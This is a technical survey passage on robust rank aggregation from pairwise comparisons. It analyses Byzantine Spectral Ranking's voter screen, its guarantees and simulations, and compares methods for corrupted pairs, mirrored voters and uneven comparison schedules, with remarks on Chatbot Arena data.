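Byzantine Spectral Ranking (BSR), which Datar and colleagues published in 2022, uses the record of who cast each vote. For each item, it looks for groups of voters whose answers differ from everyone else's in the same way and removes them. It then runs Rank Centrality on the remaining votes. They prove that this works against any strategy as long as dishonest voters are a minority. But the thresholds in the proof have no effect on datasets of realistic size, so the evidence for the version people could run comes from simulations.

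### How the screen works

Take an item i with d neighbours in the comparison graph.

1. Pick k voters at random and ask each of them to compare i with all d neighbours. Record 1 for every vote for i and 0 for every vote against it.
2. Choose a pattern of signs, with a plus or a minus for each neighbour. Add up each voter's record using those signs.
3. Find the median of the k sums. Flag every voter whose sum is at least 5δ away from it, where δ = √(Q d log k / 2) and Q is a constant of at least 1.
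4. If the number of flagged voters reaches 8k^(1–Q) + 8d_max, remove them from the data for item i.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for all 2^d patterns.
6. When every item has been through this process, run Rank Centrality on the votes that are left.

Removing a voter affects only the data for item i. Their votes can still count for other items, and the algorithm keeps no overall record of anyone's reliability.

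### Why it checks every pattern of signs

Suppose item A has eight neighbours, all exactly as good as A. An honest voter prefers A in four of the eight comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4. A dishonest group wants to push down the first four neighbours and raise the other four, so its members prefer A to the first four and the other four to A. Each of them also gives A four wins, so a voter's count of wins for A doesn't show whether that voter is dishonest.

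If the first four neighbours now get a plus sign and the others a minus sign, honest sums average 2 – 2 = 0, while every member of the group has a sum of 4. This is almost three standard deviations above the honest average.

When a pattern's signs match the signs of the errors, no terms in the signed sum cancel, so the largest signed sum over all patterns equals the sum of the absolute errors. The proof needs to bound this sum because the error of Rank Centrality depends on how large the total error in the step probabilities out of each item can be. The algorithm has to try every pattern because it doesn't know the dishonest voters' plan.

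### Why some deviant voters stay

Every voter, even an honest one, stands out on some pattern. In the example with eight equal neighbours, suppose a pattern has a plus for each neighbour that a voter ranked below A and a minus for each neighbour that the voter ranked above A. That voter's sum is then four votes from the honest average, however they voted. One outlier on one pattern is no evidence of dishonesty, so BSR acts only when many voters stand out on the same pattern.

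A few outliers also can't do much harm, because if m of the k voters answer every question wrong, they shift each pair's share of votes by at most m/k. Datar and colleagues add that a method designed to identify every dishonest voter might discard useful votes on other pairs.

The median is a reliable reference point for the screen. On any one pattern, an honest voter's sum is more than δ from its expected value with probability at most 2/k^Q. If honest voters outnumber dishonest ones by a large enough margin, more than half of all the sums are within δ of that expected value, so the median is too, whatever the dishonest voters' sums are.

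The removal limit protects honest voters. With high probability, no pattern flags more than 2k^(1–Q) + 2d_max honest voters, which is a quarter of the limit. Any group large enough to remove therefore contains at least three dishonest voters for every honest one. For this to hold across patterns, the algorithm must process patterns one at a time and leave removed voters out of later counts. Otherwise, the same dishonest voters could help remove new honest ones on each pattern. The published pseudocode is unclear on this point.

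### The fast version

The number of patterns doubles with every extra neighbour. An item with 105 neighbours, about the average in Datar and colleagues' main simulation, has 4 × 10³¹ patterns. BSR runs in polynomial time only if the number of neighbours grows no faster than log n, and even then they call it fairly slow.

The fast version splits each item's neighbours into buckets of about log₂ n and screens each bucket separately, with a new random set of k voters. Each bucket has about n patterns. With 200 items and 105 neighbours per item, each item has 14 buckets of seven or eight neighbours and fewer than 3,600 patterns in total.

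This works because the total absolute error over all neighbours is the sum of the errors in the buckets, so limiting each bucket's error limits the total. The researchers give the running time as O(n²), which is the order of the number of patterns when each item has about log n neighbours. Finding a median of k sums for each pattern multiplies the work by at least k.

Buckets also make the voters' task smaller. Each voter answers seven or eight questions about an item instead of 105.

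### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantee for the full version has three conditions:

- The number of Byzantine voters is at most F = (1 – ε)K/2, for some ε > 0.
- Each pair enters the comparison graph independently with the same probability, which makes it an Erdős–Rényi graph. This probability is at least 10C² log n / n, where C is a constant that also sets how likely the guarantee is to hold.
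- Each compared pair receives k ≥ 18 d_max/ε² votes.

With high probability, the scores then satisfy

relative L2 error ≤ 480 b^(5/2) · max( d_max/k, √(log k / d_min) ),

where b is the score skew.

The number of votes required rises steeply as the dishonest share approaches one half. It is 28 times d_max when 10 per cent of voters are dishonest, 50 times at 20 per cent, 113 times at 30 per cent and 450 times at 40 per cent.

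The two error terms come from two groups of dishonest voters who can survive the screen. The first group is flagged but too small to remove. It can include about 8d_max of the k voters, which gives the term d_max/k. Voters in the second group avoid a flag because their sums are close enough to the median. In the proof, each of their sums can be up to 9δ from the honest average. Dividing this difference by the d neighbours gives an error per vote proportional to √(log k / d).

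More votes per pair shrink the first term but not the second. An honest voter's sum varies by about √d votes through chance, so a dishonest voter can hide a bias of about that size. Adding voters doesn't shrink the second term either, because the dishonest ones among them can hide the same bias. More neighbours per item do shrink it, because the hidden bias per vote falls as 1/√d.

The paper's informal statement of the result, near the start, gives only the term d_max/k. But the condition on k keeps that term below 1/18, and the second term is larger whenever some item has fewer than about 3,500 neighbours, so in practice the second term determines the bound. With honest votes, by contrast, the bound for Rank Centrality falls towards zero as votes per pair increase.

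The fast version needs k ≥ 18(2 + C/8) log n / ε² votes per pair and a pair probability of exactly 10C² log n / n. Its bound is

relative L2 error ≤ 480 b^(5/2) · max( log n / k, √(log log n / log n) ).

The last term approaches zero very slowly as the number of items n grows, from 0.58 for a hundred items to 0.44 for a million. Even for items with equal scores (b = 1), the whole bound drops below 1 only when n has about 1.5 million digits. The theorem therefore gives no useful error bound for any real dataset, but it does show that the error approaches zero as n grows, which the earlier failure theorem rules out for plain Rank Centrality.

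### Why no method can survive a dishonest half

Datar and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do the same when F is K/2 or more. The proof compares two situations that produce the same data.

The items form two equal groups, X and Y, and the voters form two equal camps. In the first situation, the true scores are 2 for every item in X and 1 for every item in Y. Camp 1 is honest and votes by these scores. Camp 2 is dishonest and votes as if the scores were reversed, with 1 for X and 2 for Y. In the second situation, the reversed scores are the true ones, camp 2 is honest, and camp 1 is dishonest.

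Each camp votes the same way in both situations, so an algorithm given only the votes can't distinguish the two situations. If it gave accurate scores with probability above one half in each, the two probabilities would add up to more than 1, and some outputs would have to be accurate for both. That is impossible because the two sets of true scores are so far apart that no output can have a relative L2 error below 0.32 in both.

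Giving every item the same score, which ignores the votes, has an error of exactly 0.32 in each situation. So in this example, no algorithm can guarantee a smaller error with probability above one half in both situations.

If more than half the voters are dishonest, those in excess of the number of honest voters can vote in a fixed way. Even an algorithm that could identify and ignore these extra voters would be left with equal numbers of honest and dishonest voters, and so no honest majority to rely on. BSR therefore tolerates the largest possible share of dishonest voters, although other methods might need fewer votes or give smaller errors.

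The proof assumes that the organizer knows only the votes. With a few trusted voters, or some pairs whose correct order is already known, the organizer could tell which camp was honest.

### Thresholds too high to use

Suppose an item has ten neighbours, k is 100 and Q is 1. Then δ is 4.8, so the screen flags only voters who are at least 24 votes from the median. But each voter casts only ten votes on the item, so two voters' sums can't differ by more than ten. The screen therefore flags nobody, and BSR gives the same result as Rank Centrality. The removal limit isn't reached either, since that would take 88 flagged voters out of 100.

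The algorithm can flag a voter only if 5δ ≤ d, which with Q = 1 requires d ≥ 12.5 log k. Combined with the theorem's condition on votes, this means each item needs at least 93 neighbours, so the algorithm would have to check about 10²⁸ patterns for each item. Under the theorem's conditions, the full version is therefore far too slow to run whenever it can flag voters.

Datar and colleagues do a similar calculation for the fast version and find that its threshold takes effect only above 1.18 × 10²¹ items. They assume log n votes per pair, which is fewer than their theorem requires. With the required number of votes and buckets of log₂ n neighbours, the threshold takes effect only above about 10²⁹ items.

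Some of this gap arises because the proof sets the flagging threshold higher than necessary. If more than half the sums are within δ of the honest average, the median is too, so a threshold of 2δ would be enough to avoid flagging typical honest voters. In the example with ten neighbours, this would lower the threshold from 24 to 9.6, which is still almost the largest possible difference.

The researchers set the thresholds for their experiments by hand. These thresholds are reasonable, but the theorems don't cover them. A voter is flagged for being more than 1 + √s votes from the median, where s is the size of the bucket, and flagged voters are removed once there are at least k/20 of them, where k is the number of voters. With a bucket of eight and 100 voters, this means flagging anyone at least four votes from the median and removing the flagged voters if there are five or more. If the items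 are evenly matched, fewer than one honest voter in a hundred is that far from the median on any given pattern.

### Simulations with 200 items

In the main test, Datar and colleagues drew scores for 200 items evenly from 1 to 100 and averaged each result over ten runs. With k = 100 votes per pair and about 53 per cent of pairs compared, each run used roughly a million votes. A hundred votes per pair is still too few for the fast version's theorem, which would require more than 200 when almost no voters are dishonest and about 1,300 when 30 per cent are.

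The dishonest voters followed one of four strategies. Fixed-order voters all followed the same random ranking. Opposite-weight and mirrored voters behaved as described earlier. "Random subset" voters chose at random for each pair whether to vote honestly or pick the weaker item. The table compares Rank Centrality (RC) with the fast version of BSR.

| Strategy | Error at 10%, RC | Error at 10%, fast BSR | Error at 30%, RC | Error at 30%, fast BSR | Tau at 30%, RC | Tau at 30%, fast BSR |
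|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Opposite-weight | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Mirrored | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Random subset | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The fast version had a lower error than Rank Centrality in every case. The researchers describe it as about twice as good against fixed-order voters, the hardest type for it to handle, but the ratio of Rank Centrality's error to its own falls from 3.5 with 10 per cent dishonest voters to 1.7 with 30 per cent. With no dishonest voters, Kendall's tau was 0.98 for the fast version and 0.97 for Rank Centrality, so screening did not harm the ranking when the data were honest.

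Rank Centrality failed almost completely when 30 per cent of voters were opposite-weight. Its tau was 0.15, close to that of a random ranking, and its error was 0.46, hardly better than the 0.49 from giving every item the same score. At this share, opposite-weight voters reverse the majority in every pair whose scores differ by a factor of less than 2.5, which is about 60 per cent of pairs when scores are spread evenly from 1 to 100.

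Opposite-weight voters are also the easiest to detect. On a typical pair in this simulation, an opposite-weight voter's vote differs from the average honest vote by 0.69. Over a bucket of eight pairs, this adds up to about 5.5 votes on the pattern that exposes them, which is the same for all of them. A fixed-order voter differs by only 0.5 per pair on average, or four votes per bucket. This is right at the threshold, so many fixed-order voters go undetected.

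Mirrored voters hardly affected the order even without a screen, as expected on a nearly balanced schedule. Removing them mainly improved the scores.

A second test used fixed-order voters and between 50 and 250 items, with k equal to the number of items. When 20 per cent of voters were dishonest, the error of Rank Centrality stayed at about 0.27, while the fast version's fell from 0.13 to 0.09. This agrees with the theory, but votes per pair and the number of items grew together, so the test can't show which produced the improvement.

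Byzantine Spectral Ranking mentions Sync-Rank only as a method for noisy data and does not test it. Since on win-loss data Sync-Rank behaves much like a plain count, it would probably have done little better than Rank Centrality. A comparison with a simpler voter filter, such as one that drops the voters who disagree most often with the majority, would have been more informative. Without it, we can't tell from the results whether checking all the sign patterns is worth the trouble.

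### An attacker who knows the thresholds

None of the four strategies is designed to avoid the screen, although the Byzantine voters in the theory know the algorithm. Avoiding the screen is not difficult with the hand-set thresholds.

Suppose 20 of the 100 voters want to promote item A, and a bucket contains eight neighbours that are exactly as good as A. If all 20 vote for A every time, each gives A eight wins, four more than the median, and the screen removes them. If each instead votes against A once, with the group spreading these losses across the neighbours, each gives A seven wins, only three more than the median.

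A pattern with a single minus sign can still expose the voters who let that particular neighbour win, but there are only two or three of them, and removal requires five. Honest outliers will sometimes bring the number up to five, but most of the group will stay. A's share of the votes rises from 50 to about 57.5 per cent, compared with 60 per cent without the screen, so the screen prevents only about a quarter of the damage here.

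The full theory also allows for some hidden bias, which produces its second error term. Stricter thresholds would limit this bias further but remove more honest voters.

### Sushi rankings

Datar and colleagues point out that most real datasets don't record who cast each vote, and that voters have rarely compared one item with many others. They therefore used a survey in which 5,000 people each ranked ten kinds of sushi, since a full ranking implies an answer for all 45 pairs. Each item had only nine neighbours, so they could run the full version of BSR, again with a flagging threshold set by hand.

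The dishonest voters submitted a fixed random ranking, the reverse of the true ranking, or the reverse with some random swaps.

| Strategy | Error at 10%, RC | Error at 10%, BSR | Error at 20%, RC | Error at 20%, BSR | Tau at 20%, RC | Tau at 20%, BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Reversed | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Reversed with swaps | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

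The researchers tested each strategy with 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent dishonest voters. BSR had the lower error in nine of these twelve settings. Its ranking was better in five settings, about the same in four and worse in three. The three worse rankings all came from tests with fixed-order voters. Five of the ten kinds of sushi had similar scores, so small errors could easily change their order. The ten runs with fixed-order voters also varied widely, so the differences there may be due to chance.

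Nobody knows the true scores of the ten kinds of sushi, so the researchers used the scores that Rank Centrality produced from the original rankings in their place. This gives Rank Centrality zero error when there are no dishonest voters, which the researchers acknowledge is a big advantage. The test therefore measures how well each method recovers the original Rank Centrality result, and it can't show which method better reflects what people like.

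The survey data also violate the proof's assumption that honest voters share the same scores and answer each question independently. Under that assumption, if ten items are equally good, an honest voter prefers a given item in all nine of its comparisons with probability 1 in 512. But when people submit complete rankings, everyone who ranks the item first prefers it in all nine comparisons, and that is one voter in ten if the rankings are random. Honest people with strong tastes can therefore look like a coordinated group.

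In any ranking of preferences, the screen may remove honest voters from an item's data. If a fifth of the public truly dislikes an item that the rest enjoy, the votes of that fifth look the same as votes from people paid to vote against it. BSR is better suited to questions on which honest voters would differ only by chance, such as which of two photographs is sharper.

### What the method asks of a data collector

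An organizer who wants to use BSR needs more than a table of results:

- A lasting identity for each voter, so that all of a person's answers about an item can be checked together.
- Control over who sees which pair. The theory requires the organizer to fix the assignments before voting starts.
- Complete answers from each voter on a whole set of neighbours, or on a whole bucket in the fast version. The algorithm has no rule for questions that voters skip.
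- A pool of voters in which the dishonest are a minority, which requires protection against fake accounts.

In a study with 200 items, 105 neighbours each and 20 per cent dishonest voters, the full version's theorem would require at least 5,250 voters for each item, each answering 105 questions, or about 110 million answers in total. Rank Centrality needs only a constant number of votes per pair when everyone is honest, and Datar and colleagues leave open whether a method could succeed with far fewer votes per pair than their theorem requires when some voters are dishonest.

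Open leaderboards collect very different data. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,795,852 Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models from 2023 and 2024. The votes came from 491,867 identifiers derived from network addresses, averaging fewer than four votes each. If all models appeared equally often, a voter would need about 450 votes, on average, to meet a given model seven times. The site chose the pairs itself, as BSR requires, but it did not arrange for any voter to compare one model with a whole set of others.

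A small group of regular users might provide enough data. In the same log, the most active 1 per cent of identifiers cast 22 per cent of the votes on pairs of models that had not changed. An organizer could invite such users to log in and complete assigned sets of comparisons, but the ranking would then reflect the tastes of unusually keen users.

A less demanding option is to check each voter separately. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) describes a test that compares each of a user's votes with earlier votes on the same pair and combines the results into one measure of how unusual the user is. The test works on whatever pairs the user saw. Unlike BSR, it does not look for groups, and a vote between two closely matched models provides very little information.

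BSR is more realistic for a paid panel, a survey or a judged competition, where the organizer knows the voters and can assign their questions. The organizer would still have to choose the thresholds, for example by simulating honest voters with the same assignments and picking thresholds that rarely remove any of them.

### Later work

No direct successor to BSR seems to have appeared by late 2026, but researchers have worked on related problems. Lee, Makur and Singh (2026), in *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries*, consider an adversary who changes which pairs voters compare instead of how they vote.

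Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each voter a reliability β between –1 and 1 and estimate it together with the items' scores. A voter prefers item i to item j with log-odds β(θ_i – θ_j), so β is 1 for an honest voter, 0 for a random one and –1 for a mirrored one. This method also needs voter identities, but it can use any pairs a voter has judged. It gives unreliable voters less influence instead of removing them, and it can use mirrored voters' votes by reversing them.

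They tested it on 250,249 judgments of which of two faces looked older, made by 4,091 workers. On the original data, its tau was 0.580, compared with 0.575 for plain BT and 0.558 for Rank Centrality. The researchers then added simulated bad workers, up to 44 per cent of the total, who voted at random, always chose the same side of the screen, or gave reversed answers. BT and Rank Centrality became much less accurate, while the new method and others like it lost less accuracy. The comparison did not include BSR.

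Their guarantee is weaker than BSR's because it shows only that the algorithm converges to a stationary point of the likelihood, which may not be the best solution. The model also doesn't account for voters who collude to promote a false ranking of their own. Finally, changing the sign of every score and every reliability leaves the likelihood the same, so, as in the impossibility proof, telling a mostly honest crowd from one that mostly reverses its votes requires information besides the votes.

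The approach in *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) suits open leaderboards better because it limits the number of bad records instead of bad voters. It calculates how many corrupted records a claim about the ranking can withstand. This certificate stays valid as votes come in, even if attackers watch the published figure and time their false votes accordingly. The organizer still has to judge how many false votes the data might contain.

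## Methods for corrupted pairs, mirrored voters and uneven schedules

Byzantine Spectral Ranking tolerates any strategy by a dishonest minority, but it requires a record of who cast each vote. Methods that use only the table of results require stronger assumptions about the bad data, for example that it affects only some pairs or that dishonest voters follow a known rule. Other methods handle votes that are all honest but cover the pairs unevenly.

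### When every result on some pairs is false

In *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*, Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) model an adversary who tampers with the comparison results after they are collected. The adversary knows the true scores and the honest results, and can replace a pair's result, delete it, or invent one for a pair that nobody compared. All other pairs keep their honest results. This model would fit a league in which someone falsified the records of certain matches.

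Honest log-odds sum to zero around any loop, apart from sampling error, so a loop whose sum is clearly not zero must contain a false result. But an attacker can falsify results without changing any loop's sum. In an example by Agarwal and colleagues, five items have scores of 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21, and voters have compared seven pairs. The attacker wants to promote the first two items. Three of the seven pairs match a promoted item against one of the others, and in each of these the attacker multiplies the promoted item's odds by 3.5. Any loop that leaves the promoted group must also return to it, so the changes in log-odds cancel. The altered results fit scores of 14, 28, 8, 8 and 12 perfectly, so no test of fit can detect the change. The item that was last is now second, and the item that was first is now third.

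Agarwal and colleagues prove that this is the only kind of attack that can hide the true scores. With unlimited votes per pair, the table determines the scores if and only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, honest pairs outnumber false ones among the compared pairs that join the groups.

This is enough because two different sets of scores can't both agree with most of the joining pairs in every split. To show this, we put two items in the same group if both sets give the same ratio between their scores. A pair that joins two groups can agree with only one of the sets, so the sets can't both agree with most of the pairs that join any one group to the rest.

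Sparse comparison graphs fail this test easily. If a single match links the chess players of two countries, falsifying it is enough to misplace all of one country's players relative to the other's. Agarwal and colleagues found splits in two real datasets, GIF and YouTube, where one false pair could cause the same kind of error.

On random comparison graphs, the limit on corruption is a quarter of each item's pairs. An attacker can divide the items into two equal halves, which puts about half of each item's neighbours on the other side. Falsifying half of the pairs that cross the divide, or about a quarter of each item's pairs, removes the honest majority among them.

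### Finding the false pairs from inconsistent loops

Checking every split would take far too long, so the algorithm looks for short inconsistent loops instead. Let n be the number of items and d the average number of neighbours.

1. List every loop of at most 4 + log n / log d pairs whose log-odds sum is too far from zero for sampling error to explain.
2. Give each pair a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The scores in every listed loop must add up to at least 1, and the average over any item's pairs must not exceed log d / (125 log n). Among all such choices, take the one with the smallest total.
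3. Delete every pair with a suspicion score of at least log d / (5 log n).
4. Run a version of Rank Centrality on the remaining pairs.

Step 2 is a linear program, which standard software can solve. The proof shows that enough honest pairs survive step 3 to link any two items by a short path. If a badly false pair also survived, it would form a short inconsistent loop with one of these paths. Each pair in that loop would have a suspicion score below log d / (5 log n), so the scores would add up to less than 1, which step 2 rules out.

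If no item has more than a share log d / (125 log n) of false pairs, then with high probability the absolute errors of the scores add up to at most

c · b² log b · √( log n / k ),

where the true scores sum to 1, c is a constant, b is the score skew and k is the number of votes per pair. The tolerated share can never exceed 1/125, or 0.8 per cent, which is far below the theoretical limit of 25. With 1,000 items and 50 neighbours each, it is 0.45 per cent, or less than one pair per item, so the guarantee covers no corruption at all.

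The loop check also needs many votes. With the proof's margin for sampling error, even triangles are informative only if k exceeds 25(1 + b)² log n. For 50 items, that is about 880 votes per pair with a score skew of 2, and 11,800 with a skew of 10.

In simulations, the filter did much better than the theorem guarantees. Agarwal and colleagues used 50 items with about eight neighbours each, and falsified between 5 and 25 per cent of the pairs in the way described above. The errors of maximum likelihood and an ordinary spectral method rose steadily with the share of false pairs, while the filter's error stayed flat until that share became too large. But the attack changed the odds between the two groups by a factor of roughly 50, which makes the false pairs easy to spot. A subtler attack would do less harm per pair but be harder to distinguish from sampling error.

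### Why a few bad voters can defeat the filter

The filter works only if most pairs are clean. If 1 per cent of votes are dishonest and each pair has 100 votes, 63 per cent of pairs contain at least one dishonest vote. One dishonest vote in a hundred barely changes a pair's result, but a larger share can shift the result for every pair while leaving the loops consistent. In the earlier example where opposite-weight voters turned scores of 2 and 1 into 8 and 7, the filter would delete nothing because every loop would be consistent.

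Datar and colleagues compare the two approaches by treating any pair with a Byzantine voter as corrupted. On sparse graphs, the share of Byzantine voters that the filter provably tolerates then shrinks like log log n / log² n as the number of items, n, grows, while Byzantine Spectral Ranking tolerates any share below one half. They also say an algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues for denser graphs withstands 25 per cent corruption, but that is the most that any method could withstand, and the algorithm is not proved to reach it.

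The comparison is also one-sided, because Byzantine Spectral Ranking can't repair corrupted pairs. If someone replaces all the votes on a pair with votes for the same item, every voter's record shifts in the same direction. The median shifts too, so the screen doesn't flag anyone for it. An organizer needs the loop check for suspected tampering with the records and a screen for suspected dishonest voters.

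### Repairing the matrix of log-odds

*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) also assumes that only some pairs are corrupt, but uses the structure of the whole matrix of log-odds instead of individual loops. Since BT log-odds are differences of log-scores, every row is a constant minus the same list of log-scores, so the matrix has rank two. False results on a few pairs add a second matrix, which is mostly zeros.

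Robust principal component analysis splits a matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part. Nguyen and colleagues apply it to the estimated log-odds, treat the sparse part as corruption, and turn the low-rank part back into probabilities. They then rank the items by how many opponents each one beats more than half the time. If some pairs have no votes, they first fill the gaps with a matrix-completion algorithm.

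According to the abstract, the number of false results per item that the method tolerates grows in proportion to n, the number of items. For BT, the limit is n/(1024μ²), where μ is at least 1 and measures how unevenly the information in the matrix is spread over the items. If the log-scores are evenly spaced, μ² is about 2, so the guarantee covers one false pair per item only when there are more than 2,000 items. The formula also requires more than 30 billion votes per pair to guarantee that 90 per cent of pairs among 500 items are ordered correctly, even if the stronger item in every pair wins at least 73 per cent of the time.

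When pairs are missing, the guarantee is even weaker. It covers only corruptions of size on the order of log n / n times the smallest gap between two log-scores, and an attacker would gain little from changes that small.

The simulation results are more encouraging. With 500 items, every pair compared and up to about a fifth of the pairs corrupted in some runs, the method ordered the items better than maximum likelihood, Rank Centrality and counting wins. Each corruption shifted the log-odds by 5 to 10 in a random direction. The technique removes large, isolated and uncoordinated errors most easily, so the test gives little evidence about how it would handle a planned attack.

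### Correcting for voters who reverse honest votes

Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016), in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, show how to undo the effect of mirrored voters when the aim is to find the top items. If mirrored voters cast a share e of the votes, and honest voters pick i over j with probability p, the observed share y approaches

y = (1 – e) p + e (1 – p), so p = (y – e) / (1 – 2e).

For example, with e = 20 per cent and p = 2/3, the observed share is 0.60, and the correction recovers p as (0.60 – 0.20)/0.60 = 2/3. Suh and colleagues feed the corrected shares into Rank Centrality, then refine each score by maximizing a likelihood that allows for the mirrored votes.

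If e is known, the total number of votes needed is of order

n log n / [ (1 – 2e)² Δ² ],

where Δ is the score gap at the cut between the top items and the rest, divided by the largest score. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A mirrored share of 40 per cent therefore multiplies the number of votes by 25. In simulations with 1,000 items and known values of e, the number of votes needed followed this formula almost exactly.

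If e is unknown, the organizer can estimate it from how each voter's answers go together. Suppose honest voters pick A over B with probability 0.9 and C over D with probability 0.9, and a fifth of voters are mirrored. A and C each win 74 per cent of their votes. If the two answers were unrelated, about 55 per cent of voters would pick both A and C, but the true figure is 65 per cent, because honest voters tend to pick both and mirrored voters neither. Dividing the excess by the product of the two leads over one half gives

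0.1024 / (0.24 × 0.24) = 1.78 = 4e(1 – e) / (1 – 2e)²,

and the solution below one half is e = 0.2.

Suh and colleagues use a more general version of this idea, a tensor decomposition based on how often two or three results occur together. It works only if the data show which answers came from the same voter. Their bound on the number of votes is also much worse, because (1 – 2e)⁴ and Δ⁴ replace the squares, so halving the gap multiplies the bound by 16 instead of four. They don't know whether this loss is avoidable, and they didn't test this version because it needed too much memory even for a moderate number of items.

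The correction suits accidental reversals, such as a survey in which some people misread which end of the scale was "better". Real adversaries have no reason to cast the reverse of an honest vote, and the correction can make their attacks worse. Suppose A truly beats B 52 per cent of the time, and a fifth of voters always pick B because it is weaker. A's observed share is 0.416, and correcting for 20 per cent mirrored voters lowers it to 0.36, because the formula moves every share further from one half, even if it is already on the wrong side.

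### Honest comparisons in the wrong places

Even when every vote is honest and BT is true, the choice of pairs affects how accurate a method can be. In *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) start with a random comparison graph and let an adversary add any further pairs. The votes on the added pairs follow BT. This setting is called semi-random, and the "adversary" need not be a person. Lee and colleagues give the example of a study that adds new items halfway through, so pairs of original items are over-represented.

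Extra honest votes can shrink the spectral gap, which many error bounds depend on. For example, two groups of items might be compared so that each item has three neighbours in its own group and one in the other. A random walk that picks each neighbour with equal probability then changes groups in a quarter of its steps. If voters compare more pairs within the groups, until each item has nine neighbours there, the walk changes groups in only a tenth of its steps. The smaller spectral gap makes the links between the groups look weaker, although they haven't changed.

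This can undermine the proof without making the ranking worse. With many votes per pair, the variance of a log-score difference under maximum likelihood behaves like the electrical resistance between two points in a network whose wires are the compared pairs. Adding a wire never raises the resistance, so extra honest comparisons do not make the estimated difference between any two items less certain. Yang and colleagues leave open whether ordinary maximum likelihood ever fails in this setting, and they describe a case where it succeeds even though the spectral properties deteriorate badly. The resistance argument does not apply to Rank Centrality, which uses the votes less efficiently when scores differ.

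### Reweighting the comparison graph

Yang and colleagues restore the spectral properties by giving each compared pair a weight between 0 and 1. They limit the total weight of each item's pairs to 2d, where d is now the average number of neighbours in the original random graph. Within this limit, they choose the weights that maximize the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix, which measures how well connected the graph is.

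Good weights must exist, because the original random pairs could get a weight of 1 and the added pairs a weight of 0. The algorithm works without information about which pairs were original. It repeatedly finds where the graph is most weakly connected, gives weight to the pairs that would strengthen it there, and averages the weights over all rounds. The running time is almost proportional to the number of compared pairs. The last step is a BT fit that weights each pair's votes accordingly.

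With enough votes, the largest error in any log-score is then, with high probability, at most

C · b · √( log n / (dk) ),

where C is a constant. The error shrinks with d and k at the same rate as on a purely random schedule. A bound on the largest error is more useful for ranking than a bound on the relative L2 error. If an estimate doubles one of 1,000 nearly equal scores, the relative L2 error is only about 3 per cent, but that item jumps to the top.

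Lee and colleagues prove similar bounds for Rank Centrality. Their adversary is somewhat weaker, since it can raise the probability that voters compare a pair but can't base its choices on which pairs the random graph already contains. They show that ordinary Rank Centrality keeps the usual error rate if the spectral gap stays above a constant and no item's comparisons are too concentrated. One example is a fixed number of equal-sized groups where voters are at most a constant factor more likely to compare pairs within a group than pairs across groups. As with the original theorem for Rank Centrality, the constants are far too large for practice, because no set of fewer than about 120,000 items can meet the conditions.

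When the spectral gap is too small, Lee and colleagues multiply the walk's step probabilities by Yang and colleagues' weights. Each pair's weight is the same in both directions, so the flows between the two items still cancel at the true scores. The bound matches the usual rate only if d, the number of neighbours per item, is at least of order √n, where n is the number of items. For 10,000 items, that is about 100 neighbours. Lee and colleagues suspect that a better proof could relax this condition.

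The tests used up to 135 items in three equal groups. In the largest test, items in the first group had 89 neighbours each, while items in the third had six or seven. Reweighting kept the spectral gap roughly constant as the number of items grew, and reduced the largest score error. On an ordinary random graph, it raised the spectral gap but did not improve accuracy. The tests did not include maximum likelihood, so they don't show whether that standard fit would have worked as well.

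Both sets of guarantees assume that the BT model is correct. Reweighting can't create votes on missing pairs, so it does not prevent the reversed rankings that an uneven schedule can produce when the model is wrong.

### The assumptions side by side

The table lists the share of bad data that each method provably tolerates, if its other conditions hold.

| Work | What is corrupted | Share tolerated | Voter identities needed? | What it estimates |
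|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | All results on some pairs | At most 0.8% of each item's pairs (no method can exceed 25% on random graphs) | No | Scores |
| Nguyen and colleagues | All results on some pairs | Less than 0.1% of each item's pairs | No | Order |
| Suh and colleagues, share known | Some votes, which are reversed honest votes | Any share of votes below half | No | Top items |
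| Suh and colleagues, share unknown | Some votes, which are reversed honest votes | Any share of votes below half | Yes, to link each voter's answers | Top items |
| Yang and colleagues | Only the choice of pairs | Any number of added pairs | No | Log-scores and top items |
| Lee and colleagues, reweighted | Only the choice of pairs | Any number of added pairs, if the original graph is dense enough | No | Scores |
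| Datar and colleagues | Any votes by some voters | Any share of voters below half | Yes | Scores |
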